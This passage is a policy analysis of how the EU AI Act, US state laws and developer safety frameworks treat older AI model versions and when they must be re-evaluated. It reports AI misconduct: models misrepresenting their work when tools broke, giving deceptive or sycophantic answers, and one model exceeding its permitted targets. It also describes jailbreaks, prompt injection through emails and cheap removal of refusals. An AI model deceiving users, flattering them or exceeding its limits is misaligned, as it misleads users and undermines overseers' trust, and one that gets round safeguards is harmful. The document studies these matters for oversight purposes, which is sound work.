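The broad definition places stricter demands on providers once the obligations apply. The provider must keep its documentation up to date for the model's whole life. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing and reducing that risk, and the EU's Code of Practice turns this duty into rules for updating safety reports. The provider could not avoid these duties by renaming an updated version. But until August 2027, the same definition lets a provider substantially improve an older model without taking on any of these duties.

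### Testing the rule on Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2 in July 2025, three weeks before the cut-off. Moonshot says it pre-trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens. In January 2026 it released Kimi K2.5, which it made by training K2's base model on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images.

We can estimate the compute with a common approximation:

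training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × number of tokens

Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, so its pre-training took roughly 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot then trained it further to produce K2.5, which can also understand images. This took another 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and almost doubled the total. The total is still below 10²⁵ FLOP, so neither version would be presumed to have systemic risk under the Act.

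On a literal reading of the guidelines, K2.5 counts as the same model as K2 because Moonshot, the original provider, did the extra training after the large pre-training run. K2.5 would then have until August 2027 to comply, even though it came out almost six months after the cut-off.

There is also a reasonable argument that K2.5 is a new model, which would have required Moonshot to comply from the day of release. A footnote in the guidelines describes a large pre-training run as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds a model's general capabilities. Training on 15 trillion tokens to add a new kind of input might fit that description. The literal reading seems stronger to me only because the guidelines state so plainly that later development by the provider does not create a new model.

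Another company that did the same extra training would have become the provider of a new model, because the training would have used about 97% as much compute as the original model, far above the one-third limit for outsiders. The Commission can defend treating the two companies differently, because the original provider is normally responsible for everything it does to its own model. That defence is weak during the grace period, when the original provider does not yet have to meet the obligations.

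Smaller changes to a model from July 2025 are easier to classify:

| Change made in 2026 | Likely result under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| The provider fine-tunes the model | Same model, with until August 2027 to comply |
| The provider keeps the name but pre-trains a replacement from scratch | New model, which must comply at once |
| A host rounds the weights to save money | No new provider, because rounding uses almost no training compute |
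| Another company fine-tunes the model with 1% of the original compute | No new provider |
| Another company trains it further with 40% of the original compute | The company becomes the provider of the modified model |

### Changes by other companies

The one-third limit is only an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the underlying test. A company whose modification meets this test has to document only that modification and the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission.

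A company that modifies a model often does not know how much compute went into the original. If it cannot estimate this, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For Kimi K2, this limit would be about 30 times lower than the one based on its actual compute. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore make its customers more likely to become providers.

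Compute is also a poor guide to risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly had a material effect on an open-weight model's capabilities while using far less than a third of the original compute. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, makes the same criticism. Removing a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests may take very little compute, so one of the changes that matter most for safety could fall below the one-third limit. The Commission expects few modifications to reach that limit at present.

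Lawyers disagree about when the rules start to apply to a company that significantly modifies an exempt model. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that they seem to apply to anyone who has significantly changed an older model since 2 August 2025, though only to the modified model. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* says this is unclear, because the company that modifies the model may have to comply while the original provider still has until 2027. That company may also need information that the original provider does not yet have to supply.

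Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* argues that the exemption should extend to modified models. The law firm says it would be "farcical" if changing a few parameters created obligations when the whole original model has none. The one-third limit largely prevents this, since such a change would fall far below it. The firm's wider point about legal certainty is stronger, but its solution would also exempt a company that had almost rebuilt an older model.

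Fine-tuning through an API also raises the question of who modified the model. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. When a customer fine-tunes a GPT model on OpenAI's platform, the customer chooses the data but OpenAI holds the weights. OpenAI might therefore count as the modifier, and the tuned copy would remain part of the original model.

A company can also take on obligations by changing what a product is for. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose modification makes a system high-risk may become its provider. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants will not be exempt just because the underlying model is old.

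### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not exempt older models by date. But one of its main duties, publishing a transparency report, applies only when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, a phrase the law does not define. So a model that was already in service when the law took effect never needs a report as long as it stays the same.

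Other duties in SB 53 do not depend on a new release. Developers must report critical safety incidents involving any of their frontier models within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also follow a published safety framework that covers their frontier models, and review it every year. An older frontier model can therefore be subject to incident reporting even if it has no transparency report.

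But California's law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Few models from before 2025 used that much computation. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is enough for the EU to presume systemic risk but only a fifth of California's threshold. For most older models, the computation threshold matters more than the rule about new releases.

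New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. Like that law, the amended act requires a transparency report for new and substantially modified models. An unchanged older model would therefore be treated much the same in both states, although New York requires faster incident reports, within 72 hours.

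### The case for exempting older models

Supporters of exemptions can point out that developers set prices and promised support under the old rules, and that customers built products on particular snapshots. If new rules made an old model too expensive to maintain, its developer might withdraw it early and break those products.

Customers' reliance on an older model is a good reason to let them keep it, but a weaker reason to leave it unmonitored. Recording incidents or running a new safety test does not change the answers that a customer's product depends on. Adding safeguards might, because a new filter could block requests that used to work. Reliance therefore supports notice and a transition period for changes to the service more than it supports an exemption from monitoring.

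Supporters also argue that it costs more to fix an old product than to design a new one correctly. This is true of some obligations. Removing the influence of particular data from a trained model may require training it again, and under the guidelines, providers of older models need not do so where it is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. Other duties cost much less. The statistical checks described in the previous section can detect changes in an API model for a few dollars a year. Full safety evaluations cost far more, but a developer that has already built a test for its new model can often run it on an old one. A lawmaker could exempt older models from retraining and still require tests and incident reports.

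A developer that trained a model in 2023 may also not have kept the details of its training data that the law now requires. The European Commission lets the provider leave gaps if it discloses and justifies them in its copyright policy and its public summary of the training data. Part of the exemption will therefore continue after August 2027. This risks rewarding poor record-keeping, and the duty to explain each gap only partly offsets that risk. Records of training data have little effect on whether someone can test the model today.

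The last argument is that old models will soon disappear, so making them comply isn't worth the money. Retirement dates support the premise. Four models in the first section's table were on the market before 2 August 2025: GPT-4, Claude Haiku 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the end of October 2026, nine months before the EU's deadline, developers had removed three of them from their own APIs.

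For those three, however, the grace period was in effect a permanent exemption on their developers' APIs. Two years is a short transition for a factory, but many models are not sold for that long. The argument also fails for open-weight models, because nobody can set a date when every copy will stop running. A short remaining life limits the harm only if few people misuse the model in that time.

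### Evidence from power plants

The United States has applied a similar policy to power plants for half a century. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970 and its 1977 amendments, new plants had to meet strict pollution limits, while existing plants were largely exempt until their owners made a "major modification". The permit process for new and modified plants is called new source review. Economists suspected that the exemption would lead owners to keep old plants running longer and avoid upgrades that might end it.

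In *Differential Environmental Regulation*, Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue (1993) studied 44 electric utilities over the period from 1969 to 1983. They found that stricter treatment of new plants had raised the average age of the utilities' equipment, but they did not find a statistically significant increase in emissions as a result.

The evidence on upgrades supports the same conclusion. John List, Daniel Millimet and Warren McHone (2004), in *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act*, studied manufacturing plants in New York State in the 1980s. New source review appeared to discourage owners from modifying existing plants, and did little to make dirty plants close sooner. James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, studied coal-fired power plants when the government began to enforce new source review more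 strictly. They found some evidence that owners of vulnerable plants cut their capital spending, but no detectable effect on emissions.

Old power plants remained a large source of pollution. In *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that generating units from 1978 or earlier produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010 but 75% of the sulphur dioxide. We cannot tell from these figures how much of the pollution the exemption caused, since many of the old units burned coal and might have stayed open under any rule. The studies give fairly good evidence that this kind of exemption delays replacement and upgrades, but much weaker evidence that the delay increased pollution.

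### Evidence from medical devices

Medical devices show how an exemption can spread to new products. When the United States began to regulate devices comprehensively in 1976, it let those already on the market stay. It also let manufacturers sell a new device without full clinical review if they showed that it was "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. Congress meant high-risk devices to move to the stricter process over time, but more than thirty years later some had not. The Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that regulators had cleared 228 submissions for high-risk device types through the easier route between 2003 and 2007.

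Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that regulators considered the most serious in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011). Of these, 80 involved devices cleared through the easier route and 21 involved devices that had gone through full review. Because far more devices used the easier route, these counts do not prove that it was more dangerous, but they do show that some devices capable of serious harm went through it.

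Under the Commission's definition of a model, K2.5 might inherit K2's grace period because it descends from K2, just as a new device could benefit from its similarity to an old one. The AI exemption, however, ends in August 2027, and a chain of updates can't extend it past that date.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is a more useful precedent. It has applied since May 2021, but it lets many older devices stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028 if their manufacturers do not significantly change the design or purpose. In the meantime, manufacturers must follow the new rules on monitoring and incident reporting for these devices. Article 111 of the AI Act gives older high-risk systems a similar exemption but does not require their providers to follow its monitoring and incident reporting rules.

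### Where the comparisons fail for AI models

The power plant studies give little reason to expect that Article 111 will keep many models in developers' APIs for longer. A power plant can run for fifty years, and its owner saves a great deal of money by delaying its replacement. Most API models last one to three years. Their developers also have strong reasons to retire them, since old models occupy expensive chips that could serve newer ones, and a two-year exemption is unlikely to change those incentives much.

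Age also affects AI models differently from power plants. Inspectors can measure a power plant's pollution at the chimney, and an old plant usually emits more per unit of electricity than a new one. An older AI model is often less capable than its successor, which may make it less dangerous in some respects. But its safeguards may be weaker, so nobody can infer its overall risk from its release date.

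The comparison works better for products that companies build on open-weight models. These companies decide how long to run the model, pay its developer nothing, and could lose a high-risk exemption by replacing it. If the EU's rules prolong the use of older models anywhere, it will probably be in these products, and the Act does not require exempt companies to monitor them.

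## Whether an unchanged model's risk stays the same

If a model stayed as safe as it was on the day of its release, it would matter less that nobody monitors these products. One could argue that it does, because a model with fixed weights keeps behaving in the same way. On this argument, the developer tested the model before release and judged its risk acceptable, so the risk is still acceptable and testing the model again would waste money.

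### What fixed weights guarantee

A model's risk can change even if its alias still points to the same version and no host has rounded its weights. With fixed weights, the same text produces the same probabilities for the next token, apart from tiny differences caused by hardware. But the weights don't determine which inputs the model receives or what happens to its output. For example, a computer command written in a chat window is only text for the user to read, but the same command runs if someone has connected the model to a terminal.

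A risk judgement made at release depends on assumptions about the model's surroundings. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release. METR relied on its own tests and on what OpenAI told it about the model's expected abilities, tools and access. If those assumptions stop being true, the conclusion may no longer hold. Release tests can also miss a problem nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI found when its new test showed GPT-5.6 Sol going beyond its permitted targets.

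For deliberate misuse, a rough formula helps to separate what the weights influence from what they don't:

expected harm ≈ number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × extra harm from each success

The extra harm from an unchanged model, meaning harm beyond what a person could have done with other available tools, can rise or fall. New users can increase the number of attempts to cause harm, and better software and newly found weaknesses can make each attempt more likely to succeed. Better models elsewhere reduce the extra harm, because the person could have used one of those instead.

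The risk of an unchanged model can also fall. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree with users. It also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than further training does.

### Better prompts and software

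The classic estimate of how much a finished model can improve comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute developers would have needed to reach the improved performance by training alone. Most of the techniques reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

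Several of those techniques involved fine-tuning, which changes the weights, but others left the weights alone. Asking a model to reason step by step produced a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. Software that turned a model into an agent produced a gain of more than 10 on a programming benchmark, although it made the model about 80 times as expensive to run. Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other people's papers and did not have much confidence in any single estimate. Many newer models also reason step by step without being asked, so asking them to do it would probably add less.

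The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, describes an experiment in which staff spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, including its instructions and tools. The model's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best software also needed only about 13% as many tokens as unoptimised software to reach a 25% success rate, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts.

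AISI also looked at SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering problems. In late 2024, the best agent software increased the success rate by almost 40% over the strongest model with minimal software. Historically, someone using the previous generation's model with the best agent software could outperform someone using the newest model with minimal software. The advantage from better software has since shrunk. AISI can't tell whether software now matters less or the benchmark has become too easy to show the difference.

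Other evidence suggests that the gains are sometimes close to zero. METR (2026) measured Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 inside Claude Code and Codex, their developers' own programming products. Neither product outperformed METR's default software, which includes a very simple loop where the model acts, sees the result and acts again. For these models and tasks, simple software may already bring out most of what the model can do.

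None of these studies ran a 2024 model with 2026 software, which would be the most useful comparison for older versions. Until someone does, Davidson and colleagues' suggestion of a "safety buffer" seems sensible. A developer would add protections before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, to allow for later improvements in that ability.

### New tools and data connections

A tool can supply information that an older model's weights lack. For example, a model with a web browser can retrieve details of a software flaw discovered after its training.

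We have fewer measurements of the effect of tools alone. AISI gave successive models web search and specialist biology software. The models could retrieve genetic sequences from online databases without being told which ones to look for, but they still struggled to complete the full design task. Because the models also improved, we can't separate the effect of the tools from that of better weights in AISI's results. The cybersecurity experiment kept the model constant, but AISI changed the tools and the instructions together.

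Davidson and colleagues describe a more dramatic case, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use tools including a calculator and a search engine. It outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts and arithmetic. But its developers had fine-tuned it to use the tools, so it is not a clean example of an unchanged model either.

Connecting an unchanged model to new systems can also create new ways for it to fail. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email for a model to read and follow. A model that only answers questions typed by its user has little exposure to this attack, but once a company connects it to an inbox, attackers can email it instructions.

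An unchanged model can become riskier when a company gives it new tools. OpenAI broke the browsing tools that its models needed for a task and measured how often they misrepresented what they had done. The older o3 did so in 61% of cases and gpt-5-thinking in 11%. A company that added browsing to a product built on o3 would expose its customers to a problem that the product didn't have before.

### Newly found weaknesses in safeguards

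A jailbreak gets a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak does this across many kinds of harmful request. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and the answers it obtained were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

A model can become easier to misuse while its weights stay the same, because people with little skill can try a jailbreak once it is public. An AISI expert needed only 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system because the weakness was already public. The person who first discovered the weakness may have needed much longer. AISI did not test that system before and after the weakness became public, so we don't know how much easier it became to misuse.

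A developer that hosts a model can respond by adding or improving a filter, including for older versions if it chooses to spend the money. Nobody can do this for every copy of an open-weight model, so known weaknesses in a downloaded version accumulate.

### New groups of users

The same answer can help one person more than another. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a difficult laboratory procedure. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times higher for those who used advanced AI models than for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would correspond to about 34% of the AI group.

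A model that can write a set of instructions helps a novice more than an expert who could already write them. If the model moves from an expensive product for specialists to a free app, more of its users may be people who could not do such tasks without it.

A model's new users may also be more vulnerable than its earlier ones. For example, a company might build a companion app on an older model because it is cheap, although the developer tested it mainly as an office assistant. AISI reports that over a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. None of this evidence shows how one model's users changed over time. Developers and hosts could check their own records for such changes, but only for the copies they run.

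### When the measurement changes

A model's score can change even if the model and everything around it stay the same, as happened in METR's measurements of Claude Opus 4.5.

METR estimates a model's "time horizon". It collects tasks, mostly in software and research, and records or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

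In this formula, t is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. It doesn't measure how long the model can work without help.

METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. In January 2026, it published a new estimate of 320 minutes (METR, 2026), after increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228, correcting some old ones and moving to different testing software. When METR ran the original tasks on the new software, the estimate was 270 minutes. That 19-minute drop came from the new software and chance differences between runs. The rise from 270 to 320 minutes came mainly from the new set of tasks, though chance could also have contributed.

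Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty. METR (2026) emphasises that the original estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For other models, the revision made a larger difference:

| Model | Original estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 snapshot) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
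| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimates changed again in March, when METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical method, reducing the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The choice of tasks can affect the estimates even more. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but leaving out the tasks that METR had made public would have cut it to just over 7 hours.

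If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above three hours, GPT-5 would have been below the limit on the original tasks and above it on the new ones. The regulator might be right to act on the second result, since METR considers the new tasks better, but it would be wrong to conclude that GPT-5 had become more capable. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by running the old and new tests on the same version, as METR did, before comparing results from different years.

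They can do this only while they still have access to the model. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in its original set. It left out some because they were no longer publicly available, and others because they needed different software or had never been close to the most capable models of their time.

### The case that older models add little risk

Someone can accept all of this and still argue against spending money on older models. The best argument is that what matters is the harm an older model makes possible beyond what people could do without it. Someone who wants to write malicious software will use the best model available. If a better one is just as easy to misuse, removing the old model would hardly inconvenience them.

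Open-weight models make this argument much stronger because, as AISI points out, users can cheaply remove their safeguards. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months.

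OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 on the index, above both GPT-4.1 at 137.6 and a late-2024 version of GPT-4o at 129.4. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released for download in April 2026, scores 151.6, about the same as GPT-5's 150. A criminal who lost access to GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or GPT-5 could therefore download something roughly as capable. On this view, safeguards on the most advanced models give society time to prepare, and that time has largely run out once an open model matches them, so testers should concentrate on new releases.

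This is a good reason to give older models lower priority for expensive tests of potential misuse. But the four-month average lag is for general ability, and the lag is longer in some fields. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, also points out that such indices test models with simple software rather than in the products people use.

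A model can become a legacy version before open models catch up with it. GPT-5 had a successor after 14 weeks. If a model with strong cyber abilities were replaced as quickly, and open models took six or seven months to match it, it would be a legacy version for about three months before any open model matched it. Developers have the most reason to keep testing for misuse during those months.

The argument also depends on the attacker being able to choose the model. Someone who wants to steal data through a company's chatbot has to attack whichever model the company uses, so a better model elsewhere doesn't make that chatbot safer.

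The argument also doesn't cover harm to a model's own users. If a product runs on an older model that gives false or flattering answers, its customers get those answers even when better models are available. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, where lower is better. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. For this kind of harm, a better successor makes it harder to justify staying with the old model.

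### Whether newer models are safer

Those results might suggest that moving everyone to the newest model would solve the problem. Comparisons of resistance to misuse are less encouraging.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of models from four families on the same 726 adversarial prompts. Twenty-six professional testers wrote the prompts to elicit help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half were text only and half included an image. Human raters then gave 82,256 ratings of harmfulness without knowing which model had produced each answer.

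| Family | Older model | Newer model | Attacks that succeeded | Outright refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | Fell substantially |
| Claude | Sonnet 3.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 9% → 19% | Fell substantially |
| Pixtral | 12B | Large | 62% → 55% | Fell slightly |
| Qwen | VL Plus | Omni | 39% → 34% | Rose |

Between the two generations, attacks became more successful against GPT and Claude and less successful against the other two families. Claude had the lowest attack success rate in both generations, and Pixtral had the highest. For these prompts, a model's family was a better predictor of its safety than its generation was.

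The GPT result depends on the type of prompt. Success with images rose from 9% to 27%, while success with text alone fell from 30% to 26%. Upgrading would therefore have made a text-only product slightly safer and a product that accepted images much less safe.

The exact figures are uncertain. The table uses the attack success rates in the paper's appendix, which match the changes that Ford and colleagues report, but the main text gives much lower rates for the older GPT and Claude models. In both sets, attacks became more successful against GPT and Claude and less successful against Pixtral. Qwen's improvement almost disappears if the main text is correct. Different people also rated the two generations, although Ford and colleagues tried to allow for this in their statistical analysis.

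It also isn't always clear which models to compare. Ford and colleagues treat GPT-5, which they accessed through the API, as GPT-4o's successor. In its system card, OpenAI lists gpt-5-main as GPT-4o's successor and pairs gpt-5-thinking, the model it offers in the API, with o3. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, gpt-5-main was close to GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking was as good as o3 or slightly better. In tests modelled on real conversations, gpt-5-main handled requests about illegal activity better than GPT-4o but did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's reviewers considered the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity.

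An update can also replace a large part of a model. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, compared the open model Show-o with its successor, Show-o2. On image-understanding tasks, 5% of attacks succeeded against Show-o and 40% against Show-o2. Show-o2 is built on a different language model, which the benchmark's developers suspect is part of the cause.

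AISI's experts tried to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to help with biological misuse. They took 10 minutes to jailbreak the older system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to jailbreak the newer one. A UK government announcement described this as progress "between model generations", but AISI does not name the systems or say that one replaced the other. Biological misuse is also among the risks that developers guard against most heavily, and AISI found much less progress in other areas.

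These findings are compatible, because safeguards improve where companies work on them. Across the models in a public attack competition, AISI found almost no relationship between general ability and resistance to attack, with ability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences and which systems they choose to give the most advanced defences.

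## When an older version must be evaluated again

After releasing a successor, a company may keep strengthening the defences around an old model or stop. Someone has to test the old model again to find out which. A re-evaluation trigger is an event, date or measured change that obliges someone to retest the model, or at least to report on it.

A good trigger for re-evaluation specifies what has to happen, who watches for it, what that person must then do, and by when. A rule such as "Test the model again if its risk changes materially" sets no deadline and makes nobody responsible for watching. It is also circular, since people may need the test to find out whether the risk has changed.

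### Calendar, change, event and measurement triggers

A calendar trigger requires a test after a fixed time, even if nobody has noticed a problem. But if someone publishes a jailbreak the day after a six-monthly test, people can use it for almost six months before the next test.

Testing more often can make the tests worse. Anthropic's original policy called for tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round three days late, and that the extra time let its teams draw out more of the model's abilities. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

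A change trigger applies when a provider alters the weights, tools, filters or other parts of the service. Because the provider knows about its changes in advance, it can test them before release. But it may not know that a customer has connected the model to a payroll system or that a host has rounded the weights. Small changes can also add up, even if none is large enough to trigger a new evaluation by itself. Providers can catch this by comparing each changed version with the last one they tested, instead of the last one they released.

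An event trigger prompts a new evaluation after an incident or a newly discovered attack. This directs attention to problems people have found, but often only after someone has been harmed. An old version with few users may produce few reports, however dangerous each use is. Because chat products don't disclose which snapshot they run, a report may name the product but not the version.

A measurement trigger applies when a test result moves past a threshold. It works only if someone is already testing the model regularly, and it catches only what the tests cover. The threshold also has to allow for chance. Suppose a monitor sends a model 500 harmful prompts and it refuses 95% of them. If two such runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between their refusal rates is

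√(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 500) ≈ 0.014

A fall of less than about 2.7 percentage points could therefore easily be due to chance. Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a monitor who tests an unchanged model every month for 18 months has a 60% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁸). Cutting the rate to 1% per test lowers that chance to 17%, but the monitor will then miss more real changes.

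Change and measurement triggers are least useful for a legacy version that its provider no longer changes, because the same prompts will keep producing much the same results. New attacks and new uses still arise outside the model, so re-evaluation of older versions depends mostly on calendar and event triggers.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all the models Anthropic had publicly deployed on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. A report in early December 2026 would have had to cover at least 18 models.

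For each model it covers, a Risk Report must document evaluations and their results, other relevant evidence, and the safeguards in place, but the policy does not require the evaluations to be new. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, as long as it justifies the grouping. A report could therefore satisfy the policy by combining an old model's launch results with an argument based on a similar but more capable model.

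That argument is fairly strong for dangerous abilities. If the newest model cannot help someone design a weapon, a weaker model from the same family probably can't either. The argument is much less reliable for safeguards and behaviour. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond its permitted targets and GPT-6 Astra never did, so judging both models by Astra's results would have been badly wrong about Sol.

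Anthropic must also publish an analysis outside the normal schedule when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same when it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already analysed. An older version will almost never meet either condition, and a new jailbreak does not by itself trigger this requirement.

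Under the policy, Anthropic plans to keep protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now, and to keep looking for jailbreaks through adversarial testing, rewards for people who report them, and intelligence about attackers. Each Risk Report must discuss noteworthy changes to safeguards since the previous one. If Anthropic significantly weakened a filter on an old model, readers should learn about it in the next report, though that report might not include new test results.

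About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The reviewer does not judge the substance, so they could confirm that a report covered every model without assessing whether its evidence was out of date.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies mainly on change triggers. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. But Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after the Hugging Face breach, so the details below may change.

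Version 2 of OpenAI's framework applies to any "new or updated deployment" that might plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability, unless OpenAI has already addressed the risks in a Safeguards Report, an internal document that describes a deployment's protections and how well they work. An existing model can come back within the framework if OpenAI changes how it is available so significantly that the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. Such changes could include allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, decides doubtful cases.

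OpenAI's rules on which deployments need testing cover smaller updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. These rules set no date for testing a released model again. If OpenAI fine-tunes or quantizes a model that did not reach its "High" capability threshold, the new copy ordinarily needs no additional safety measures.

This is surprising because OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Better prompts and software may later reveal more, as they have for other models. OpenAI has committed to following these improvements and reassessing its evaluations when necessary, but it can do that by improving its tests for future models without running them on old ones. It has a good reason to retest older models from time to time, to see whether they can do more than their launch results showed.

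If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, the framework also commits it to checking the evidence and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient. A credible published jailbreak should count as such evidence. The framework doesn't explicitly require a new test, but OpenAI probably couldn't complete the review without trying the jailbreak.

Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has added requirements at earlier stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to public release. A legacy version has already passed both reviews, so this process alone does not require another. OpenAI also monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, which could reveal a problem with an old version if "frontier" includes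 models that newer ones have surpassed.

The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. So it would not require retesting an older chatbot that flatters users or lies about its work, unless that behaviour could contribute to harm on that scale.

### Model Reports under the EU Code

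The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily as a way of complying with the AI Act, has the most detailed triggers for re-evaluation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires providers of models with systemic risk to send the AI Office a Model Report before releasing a model. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, so providers write some of their own triggers.

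After release, the provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its explanation. The Code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come true.
- The model's abilities, behaviour or access to tools and computing power have changed materially.
- People are using the model differently or have built it into different systems.
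- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Testing methods have greatly improved, or new evidence suggests that the original assessment was materially wrong.

These grounds apply to older models as well as new ones. If the provider deliberately changes a model, it must finish the update and the underlying risk assessment before releasing the change. For other grounds, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of them, which a provider and a regulator could interpret very differently.

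The Code also requires an update at least every six months, but only for a provider's most capable models on the market. It doesn't specify how many models that includes. If a provider replaces a model as quickly as OpenAI replaced GPT-5, that model might never need a six-monthly update.

Even for a top model, the provider doesn't have to send an update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access have not changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The exception for unchanged models makes sense only if little else affects their risk, and the evidence on jailbreaks and new uses contradicts that. The provider must still watch for the grounds listed above, but it has no deadline for reassessing the model.

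An updated report does not always require new tests. The provider has to carry out a full risk assessment, which normally includes model evaluations, but it can reuse earlier parts that are still appropriate. For example, a provider that adds a calendar tool to its model could probably reuse old results about biological weapons. It would have trouble defending the same results if it were updating the report because testing methods had improved.

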